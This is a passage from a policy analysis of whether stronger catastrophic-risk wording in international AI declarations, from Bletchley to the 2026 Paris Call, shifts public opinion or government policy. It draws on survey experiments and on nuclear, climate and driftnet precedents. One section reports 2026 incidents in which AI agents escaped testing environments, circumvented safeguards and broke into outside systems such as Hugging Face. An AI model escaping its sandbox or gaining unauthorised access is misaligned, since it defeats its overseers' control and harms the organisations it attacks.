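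Agreement among the endorsers can matter too. In another American experiment, unanimous approval by the UN Security Council raised support for a military intervention by six to ten points more than approval by a divided Council. By that reasoning, the General Assembly's AI resolution of March 2024, adopted without a vote, should influence voters more than the split decisions of 2026.

In most of the studies Chilton and Linos reviewed, people moved towards the international position, typically by 4 to 20 points. The table gives some of the results, including the three cases in which people moved away from it.

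| Country | Participants | What the message added | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 614 | The UN was the source of a proposal on women's rights | +11 |
| United States | 1,020 | Limits on refugees would conflict with international law | +9 |
| India | 1,469 | The same | +5 |
| Australia | 2,017 | The same | +3, not significant |
| Israel | 1,292 | The government's treatment of protesters broke human rights law | −4 |
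| Turkey | 1,292 | International law required the country to take refugees | −6 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1,000 | The International Criminal Court would investigate in the participants' own country | −10 |

Chilton and Linos note that in all three negative cases, the issue was already prominent in national politics and popular nationalist leaders had taken positions against international law. This is a reason for caution about the American results. Linos found that Republicans responded to the UN at least as readily as Democrats, but she ran her experiments years before an American administration rejected a UN role in governing AI. A UN warning about AI might now have less effect on Republicans, or even the opposite effect.

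### Precise rules and binding rules

The experiment that comes closest to testing wording itself is about torture. Wallace (2013), in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture*, presented 2,817 Americans with a case in which American officials wanted to interrogate captured fighters using methods that cause severe pain. Those who also read that international law forbids such methods were about 6 percentage points less likely to support using them.

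In a second survey, of 6,101 Americans, Wallace varied the agreement along the three scales that Abbott and Snidal use to distinguish hard law from soft law. A highly precise ban moved opinion against torture by 8 points, and giving outside bodies more power to enforce the ban moved it by 5. Opinion varied little with how legally binding the agreement was.

Drafters of AI texts may lose little public support by choosing a nonbinding form, but they probably lose some by being vague. The precision Wallace tested concerned what a government may do, which is part of a text's instruction. He did not compare a mild account of torture with a horrifying one. His result therefore supports exact instructions but doesn't show whether stronger adjectives help.

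Wallace later compared civilians with military veterans. Hearing that international law forbids torture did not change veterans' views, perhaps because they had learned the rules in training. But the precise ban shifted their views by roughly 6 points, about as much as it did civilians'. Officials who work on AI may resemble the veterans. They already know that governments have called the risks serious, so they would learn nothing from another reference to a declaration, but an exact rule might still affect what they recommend.

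Prior knowledge can also make an experiment hard to repeat. In a 2016 study of 2,159 Americans, a reference to international law reduced support for torture by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. The paper notes that people in the comparison group may already have known that torture is illegal. Experiments that test AI warnings have the same problem, since by 2026 many participants will have read that AI could kill everyone.

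### Warnings about AI and support for rules

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which people read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, described harm it already causes, or praised its benefits. The existential headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation. People in every group worried more about the present problems than about catastrophe.

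Many critics of catastrophic-risk wording had predicted that it would distract the public from present risks, but the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, quotes Hoes as concluding that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to Hoes's dismissive description of the existential warnings as "sci-fi doom", but accepts the finding because any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result. The sample was also large, at 10,800 people.

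However, people who are more worried do not necessarily want a law, and participants answered soon after reading the headlines. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They find that concern rises more readily when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and they report message tests that support this. Several of them work for organisations that want to involve the public in AI policy, so they were looking for messages that lead to action. Their conclusion is compatible with the Zurich result, because a headline can make people more worried about extinction without making them act.

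The best evidence on which AI rules people want comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal prioritized safety or innovation, put government or companies in charge, and was national or international. The researchers combined these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

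People chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points. They also preferred government to company control and international to national rules, by margins about a quarter as large. The preference for international rules did not hold in the two countries that matter most for advanced AI. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national rules. The preference for safety was weakest in China, where it fell just short of statistical significance.

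Participants who considered AI risky favoured safety more strongly than the rest. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who already differed in how risky they thought AI was, rather than making some of them more worried, and those people may differ in other ways that explain their preferences. Even combined with the Zurich experiments, this result therefore doesn't show whether a person who becomes more worried after reading a headline will also want stricter rules.

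The proposals covered AI at work, in policing and in war, but not the loss-of-control or weapons risks in the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Elite participants, those with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs, also put less weight on safety than everyone else. Few of them were probably government officials, but the difference is a reason not to assume that ministries react to warnings as the public does.

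### Messages about AI to American legislators

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI policy think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and the comparison group received only background on the think tank. The emails also presented AI policy as either an ethical or an economic matter. They recorded whether anyone clicked on the material, or registered for or attended a webinar.

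Expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent over the comparison group, and stories by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 10 per cent of the comparison offices had responded, stories would have raised the figure to 13.4 per cent. The ethical and economic versions did equally well. Offices responded more to both kinds of message in states with more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy. The response to both fits the record in California, where legislators drew on stories and expert information.

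The stories used in the experiment limit what it can show about catastrophe. The researchers' summary, reproduced by the Living Library, mentions two of them, one about competition between the United States and China and one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Neither describes mass deaths or a model beyond human control. The emails also came from a think tank, so they had none of the authority of a text signed by governments. A click may come from an assistant who never mentions the email to the legislator.

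### Between opinion and policy

Large effects on opinion can leave policy unchanged. In *No Entry in a Pandemic*, Kobayashi (2023) found that people became much less supportive of closing borders against disease when they learned that the World Health Organization advised against it. Reminders of a legal obligation to follow that advice had a similar effect. Yet many governments closed their borders during the COVID-19 pandemic. Media coverage suggests that an important reason was that few people knew about the advice. Researchers can make sure that every participant reads a recommendation, but most voters have probably never heard of the Hiroshima Code.

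Legislators who mention an international example may vote for other reasons. Linos showed that American politicians referred to other countries' policies when they debated health care. Zaring objected that members of Congress might discuss France in public and then vote for a bill because someone had promised them a road project.

Experiments with elites and officials are rarer, and their results are mixed. In the Pakistani study, elite participants became much more supportive of women's rights proposals when they learned that the UN backed them. Among German members of parliament, references to breaches of international law had the most effect on those who already considered that law legitimate. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (Busby, Kafura and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with American foreign policy elites on whether international approval affects support for military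 action. None of the experiments described here varied the risk wording of an OECD, G7 or UN text on AI.

### A direct test on officials

Such an experiment is feasible. Researchers could ask civil servants and legislative staff to read a one-page draft of an international declaration on advanced AI and then advise a minister. Eight versions would cover every combination of three changes:

- "serious harm" or "catastrophic harm" (intensity);
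- no named danger, or help with making biological weapons (specificity);
- a request to consider safeguards, or a request to publish testing rules within a year (instruction).

Participants would say whether they recommend binding rules and would divide a fixed budget between AI testing and other work. The draft should be openly hypothetical, so that nobody is misled about a real text or remembers reading it before.

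Each participant's answer counts in all three comparisons, which reduces the sample needed. If half the officials would recommend binding rules anyway, about 800 participants would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point effect from any one change. Detecting a five-point effect would take about 3,100. Recruiting that many would be difficult but feasible in a large country. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys of local officials from 2022 and 2023.

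A survey of this kind would miss any effect that works through headlines, campaigners or parliamentary questions, and officials face no consequences for their advice on a hypothetical text. Researchers could get closer to real decisions by briefing legislators in person. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes doing this in a southern American state. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, gave each of about 75 legislators four of them at random, and looked at whether the information changed their positions. A similar study could brief legislators on pending AI bills, quote an international warning to a randomly chosen half, and compare how the two groups vote.

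## Whether stronger catastrophic-risk wording would have mattered

Researchers have not yet varied the risk wording of a real AI text and measured how officials respond. Any judgement about stronger wording therefore depends on comparing the AI texts with one another and with older texts on nuclear weapons, climate change and fishing.

### The counterfactual

The claim that stronger wording would have mattered can be tested only if the text and the words to change are specified. Suppose the Paris summit statement of February 2025 had included the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm", with every commitment unchanged, and the same 58 countries had signed it. The added phrase would have mattered if, by November 2026, it had led any of those countries to pass a law, fund an institute or make a developer run a test that it otherwise would not have.

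People who wish governments had used stronger wording usually imagine a text that is not only more intense but also more specific about the danger, with an instruction for someone to act on it. They may also be imagining more worried governments. A government that insists on the word "catastrophic" was probably more willing to regulate to begin with, so the word could not be credited with all of its later laws.

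A stronger statement might also have lost some signatories, which makes its effect hard to compare with that of the actual text. People from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but only 58 countries signed its mild statement.

### Stronger words and fewer signatures

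The effect of losing signatories depends on which countries leave. Let *w* be a country's share of the world's work on advanced AI, and *p* the chance that the text changes policy there. The sum of *w* × *p* over all signatories gives a rough score for the text.

Suppose, for illustration, that American and Chinese developers do 90 per cent of AI development. A mild text that every country signs, with a 2 per cent chance of changing policy in each, would be expected to affect 2 per cent of that development. If stronger wording raises the chance to 10 per cent but leads the United States and China not to sign, the expected share falls to 1 per cent (10 per cent of development × a 10 per cent chance). The chance would have to reach 20 per cent to match the mild text.

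The result reverses if the American and Chinese governments would have ignored both versions. The mild text's score is then only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, while the strong text's score is still 0.01. Weakening a text to keep a reluctant government as a signatory helps only if that government might act on what it signs.

Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that wide membership conflicts with demanding terms when all members must adopt the same policy. If each state can accept a different level of commitment, reluctant states can join without weakening the commitments of more willing ones. Drafters of AI texts could likewise vary what they ask each state to do, but this approach works less well for risk wording, since every signatory to a declaration endorses the same description of the danger.

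### Bletchley and Paris

The AI texts don't show the expected pattern of countries declining to sign stronger wording. The Bletchley Declaration used the strongest adjective for AI risk, and the United States, China and the United Kingdom all signed it. The 2025 Paris statement was milder, and The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) lists China among the statement's signatories but not the United States or the United Kingdom.

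Neither government that refused to sign complained that the warnings were too strong. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Firmer wording on security might therefore have made the British more willing to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The Americans were objecting to rules, however they were worded. The American government had also changed since Bletchley, which explains its refusal better than any difference between the two summits' texts.

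The Bletchley signatories then adopted different policies. The EU finished a binding law it had proposed in 2021. Britain set up an institute but passed no law on frontier AI, while the United States introduced reporting requirements and later revoked them. China regulated mainly content and services, for example by requiring labels on AI-made material from September 2025. Because they had all signed the same text, its wording cannot explain these differences. The declaration could still have moved all their policies slightly in the same direction, but comparing signatories would not reveal that effect.

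By June 2025 many of these governments were talking more about growth than safety. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, note that the AI statement from that month's G7 summit in Canada often used the words "growth", "prosperity" and "competitiveness". They suggest that rapid progress in AI had pushed governments to compete for its benefits. Nobody had withdrawn the Bletchley Declaration, but its warning of catastrophe did not prevent this shift.

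### The texts of 2026

Governments returned to the dangers of advanced AI in 2026 without repeating their earlier language about catastrophe. According to the Japanese prime minister's office, the title of the G7 leaders' working lunch on AI in Évian, France, on 17 June referred to the technology's safe, rapid and efficient adoption. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* mentions talks on a "trusted partners" scheme. President Trump had used the same phrase two weeks earlier in his executive order on access to advanced models, but it is too common to prove a connection.

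Three more texts followed. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a call for control of frontier models on 21 September, the G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, and French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November.

| Text | Strongest risk wording | Firmest instruction | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
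| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "catastrophic" harm | Support a scientific research network | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Risks to the integrity of information | Mostly support for shared projects | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | "serious risks to safety and security" | Companies should adopt mandatory testing before release | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not on the list |
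| G7 digital ministers, October 2026 | Loss of control; chemical and biological misuse | Consider a high-level group | Took part | Not a member | Took part |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "loss of control"; "large-scale damages" | Developers must be able to shut models down | Took part but did not sign | Did not sign | Took part; not on most lists of signatories |

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) reproduces the September text, which had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that the call doesn't create this institution or define the thresholds.

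France did not sign. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* warned against treating a missing signature as opposition to the principle. The warning was sound, because seven weeks later Macron produced his own text on the same subject.

In October, French officials described the G7 ministers' discussion in a chair's statement, which lets a host summarise a meeting without asking everyone to sign. According to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a report for a Japanese news site, the chair listed as risks unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The possible responses included a high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate tracks on technology, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but the ministers did not decide to create one.

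They also wanted to build on existing work, including the Hiroshima reporting framework. By 2 October, 31 organisations had published answers to its revised form, compared with 19 in the first round of April 2025. *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, a Jiji Press report, adds that ministers agreed to consider common methods of assessing risk. American officials took part in the meeting, although their government had signed neither the 2025 Paris statement nor the September call. A forum that requires no signature can therefore keep a reluctant government in the discussion, but it gives outsiders less basis for holding that government to account.

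### The Paris Call

Signatories of the Paris Call were more specific about the dangers of AI, and what they would do about them, than governments had been at Bletchley. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, with a focus on cyberattacks, weapons and "loss of control", and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results. Developers committed to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, and governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

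The word "catastrophic" does not appear in the text, even though only willing governments signed it and they had no need to soften it for the United States or China. The signatories acknowledged earlier work including the Hiroshima process, the Seoul Commitments and the September call, but not the Bletchley Declaration. Their list included the texts that had given companies something to do and left out the one with the most alarming wording, although diplomats choose such lists for many reasons.

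Most accounts list six signatory states. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil-society signatories. The Dutch government's page adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but it probably lists participants as signatories. Its nine countries are the host and the eight whose leaders joined the meeting, according to the German news agency report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, and Japan has said that it did not sign. The Call remains open, so the list may grow.

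Five of the six states had already signed the September call, and France was the only addition. The other 15 countries that signed the call are missing, but their absence doesn't show that the firmer commitments deterred them, because none of their leaders took part in the meeting.

Japan is a more informative case. ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the meeting that loss of control was a new security challenge. Her government then declined to join the text, and its chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, said that it should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage. Japan accepted the risk wording but objected to the commitments, so milder wording about the danger would probably not have persuaded it to sign.

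British Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of his country's institute and plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to advance international standards, according to Libnanews' *Seguridad internacional de la AI* (2026). He may prefer a forum that his own government chairs, as Macron apparently did in September.

Even the Call's firmest promises are qualified. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments will only explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the Call as too weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The Call is too recent to have changed any policy.

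### The 2026 incidents

Apart from any change in wording, AI companies disclosed break-ins by their own models between the growth-minded summit of June 2025 and the calls for control in autumn 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports.

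About two months later, the leaders behind the September call referred to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. These incidents meet two of the tests for influence, because they came first and the signatories gave them as a reason. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* also identifies reports of such behaviour as the trigger for the initiative. There is no equally direct evidence that any text considered so far prompted 20 governments to act at once.

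The timing and the stated reasons make it likely that the incidents moved governments more than any earlier declaration had, though other events contributed. Trump's order on access to advanced models and the Évian summit both came before the July attack, so interest in the subject was already returning. In September, shortly before the call, leaders of AI companies urged slower development, and the UN General Assembly gave heads of government an occasion to launch the call.

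They also supplied information, which learning requires in Simmons and her co-authors' account. The Trump administration had limited its testing centre to "demonstrable risks", and after July 2026 officials could point to agents that had left a test environment and attacked a real company. This is still far from permanent loss of control, but it is more persuasive than stronger wording.

So far, however, the incidents have mainly led to more nonbinding texts. Japan may be an exception, because Takaichi told the Paris meeting that her government was reviewing the AI Promotion Act and related rules in response to new challenges. If the review results in duties for developers, its records could show whether officials cited the hacking incidents, the Hiroshima Code or something else.

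A nonbinding text written before an accident can help governments agree on a treaty afterward. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued voluntary guidelines on how governments should warn their neighbours of a radioactive release. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government was slow to tell other countries. That September, IAEA members adopted a binding convention on early notification. The accident had created the political will for a treaty, and negotiators were able to finish it in five months because they could base it largely on the detailed wording of the guidelines. An AI text that defined a reportable incident could help negotiators in the same way, but if it only warned of catastrophe in general terms, they would still have to draft the details.

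### "Catastrophic humanitarian consequences"

The history of nuclear disarmament offers the best support for the idea that strong adjectives matter. In May 2010 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons" in a final document they agreed by consensus.

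Campaigners and sympathetic governments built on the phrase. Sixteen states issued a joint statement on the humanitarian consequences in 2012, and by 2015 a similar statement had 159 supporters. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the evidence, including how a single explosion would affect a city's hospitals. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Its preamble repeats the warning of catastrophic humanitarian consequences almost word for word.

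The phrase gave campaigners wording that the nuclear-armed states had accepted. But earlier texts had contained equally strong language. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty opens with the "devastation that would be visited upon all mankind" by nuclear war, yet no ban followed for nearly half a century. In 2010 the words came with an organised campaign and backing from the Red Cross, whose president had called for action on humanitarian grounds shortly before the conference. Some of the people who used the phrase had also helped get it into the document, so the campaign might well have succeeded with another text.

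Strong wording contributed to the treaty, which became binding on its members in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The only vote against it came from the Netherlands, a member of NATO. The Dutch government had attended the negotiations because its parliament insisted, but this domestic pressure didn't change its position. China's nuclear arsenal has more than doubled since 2010.

For AI, the comparable result would be strict rules in countries with no leading developers. The September call partly fit this pattern, since neither the United States nor China was on the list. But unlike nuclear weapons, which belong to governments that can refuse a treaty, most advanced AI belongs to companies that want to sell abroad. A group of countries with large markets could therefore affect it without US or Chinese consent.

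### The 1.5°C aim

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they disagreed for years about how much warming was dangerous. The 2015 Paris Agreement set a numerical aim of holding warming well below 2°C and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C.

Governments also asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, to report on the lower figure. In October 2018 it found that, on most pathways to 1.5°C, the world's net carbon dioxide emissions would fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach zero around 2050. This gave governments a date based on the temperature goal that they could put in a law.

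A week after the IPCC report came out, British ministers asked their statutory climate advisers whether the country should adopt a net-zero target. The advisers recommended one for 2050 in May 2019, and Parliament made it law the following month. The ministers' request cited both the Paris Agreement and the IPCC report, so the target can't be attributed to either alone.

The figures also gave campaigners a claim they could take to court. In 2021 a Dutch court used them when it ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions, but did not find enough scientific agreement on a specific percentage for one company.

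Unlike the AI texts, the 1.5°C aim is part of a treaty, although "pursuing efforts" is a weak obligation. It also describes an outcome that scientists can measure, and they can tell that the world is missing it: 2024 was the first calendar year about 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. Nobody has a comparable measure of how close AI is to catastrophe. The thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul were an attempt to create one, and the Bletchley signatories' support for a scientific report resembles the request to the IPCC. But governments had already named a target when they made that request, and they set none for the International AI Safety Report.

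Alarming language still had a role in the climate talks. Small island states had campaigned for the lower limit with the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". The slogan persuaded people, though the text included the number but not the slogan.

### The driftnet moratorium

In the 1980s, fleets from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan fished the North Pacific with driftnets tens of kilometres long, which also killed dolphins, seabirds and turtles. In December 1991 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 46/215 without a vote. It asked all members of the international community to halve large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by 30 June 1992 and to stop it by the end of that year.

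The resolution was not binding, and its wording on harm was more restrained than that of the 2010 nuclear document. Yet the three main fleets largely stopped using driftnets on schedule. Anyone could tell whether a ship was still using one after the deadline, and governments did not first need to agree on a new definition of danger.

The United States backed the deadline with trade sanctions. It had already threatened measures against countries that refused to cooperate on driftnets, and in November 1992 Congress provided for port restrictions and bans on fish imports. Taiwan, which is not a UN member and had no vote on the resolution, also stopped driftnet fishing. This suggests that access to the American market mattered more than having agreed to the text.

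The nonbinding resolution still affected how the pressure worked. Congress used its terms and deadline as the standard for deciding which countries to punish. In 1996, American campaigners used the resulting law to persuade a US court to make their government identify Italy, whose boats still used driftnets in the Mediterranean, as a violator.

The driftnet fleets were also easier to influence than AI developers would be. The United States was not among the main offenders, and its salmon fishers wanted the nets gone. By contrast, it is home to many of the leading AI companies and opposes a UN role. The EU is the nearest equivalent to an outside enforcer, since it can fine developers that sell in its market and has already put some of the G7's wording into its law.

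### If advocates had had more to quote

Supporters of stronger wording can argue that governments never tested it properly. Diplomats repeated the nuclear phrase for years, each time with more signatories, while the AI summits dropped "catastrophic" after Bletchley. If the word had reappeared in Seoul and Paris, a member of parliament could have asked a minister after each summit what the government was doing about a danger it kept acknowledging, and officials seeking money for testing could have quoted it to the treasury. This would have mattered most in a country like Britain, where the government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules and then delayed them.

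Stronger wording might not have mattered, because advocates could already find it elsewhere. California's legislative analysts cited the AI experts' statement on extinction risk but not the Bletchley Declaration. A government's signature carries a different authority from a scientist's, and UN endorsements did sway people in Linos's experiments, but those endorsements were for particular policies. If a declaration called AI potentially catastrophic but recommended little, campaigners would still have to explain what a minister had failed to do.

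So stronger wording would probably have helped only a little, and most where campaigners already had a bill or budget request that the government was hesitating over. Evidence of such an effect would be a parliamentary question that quotes the declaration, followed by a decision that officials justified in the same words. None of the legislative histories shows this.

### Where developers build the models

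On a pessimistic view, no wording would have changed much in the United States or China. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which included the word "catastrophic". The United States later cancelled its reporting requirements, and Chinese developers that joined the Seoul Commitments had published no safety framework by the end of 2025. Stronger wording could have added little to what both governments had already agreed to say. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris meeting, but his government did not sign.

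BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also questions how effective the Paris Call can be without the two leading AI powers. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, drew a different conclusion from the September initiative. He argued that people were losing control of the companies rather than the technology, and that a global agreement would take years. He wanted governments to enforce existing EU legislation and laws against hacking. If he is right, both stronger and milder declarations distract from powers governments already have.

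However, national governments don't fully control what AI developers in their countries do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although the United States did not, and California and the EU impose duties on American developers. A text can therefore affect an American company through the company's own commitment, a state law or the rules of a foreign market. Company commitments are unreliable, because Google and Meta did not sign the Call and the companies that did can decide for themselves what counts as "appropriate" evaluation. But they still weaken the claim that the wording is irrelevant if the United States doesn't sign.

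### Specific dangers, dates and follow-up

The remaining view is that drafters should have focused on something other than stronger wording. The EU's AI Act adopted Bletchley's exact phrase "unintended issues of control" but not the word "catastrophic." The Seoul deadline brought six safety frameworks within two weeks. The driftnet resolution set two dates and a clear rule, and the climate aim became useful to legislators once scientists had derived a date from it. In each case, people outside the negotiations had something they could check.

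The evidence for this view is better, though Downs and his co-authors' selection objection applies to it too. Japan, for example, announced the end of its driftnet fishing a few weeks before the General Assembly adopted the resolution. Specific commitments can also deter countries from signing, as Japan's refusal in November 2026 suggests, and they are no use unless someone follows them up. The Seoul ministers named two precise dangers and planned thresholds for the next summit, but the 2025 Paris statement contained none.

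A specific commitment with a deadline would therefore have been more likely to change national policy than a stronger adjective. Suppose the Bletchley signatories had dropped the word "catastrophic" and instead agreed to publish, within a year, which dangerous capabilities they would test for and who would do the testing. China and the United States might have refused. If they had signed, members of parliament and journalists could have asked for the list once the year was up, and a government without a testing body would have had to find one or explain why it hadn't.

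The Paris Call could allow a similar experiment. Its signatories promised to publish evaluation results in a shared repository but set no deadline. If some of them now adopt one and others don't, researchers could compare what the two groups publish under the same risk wording.
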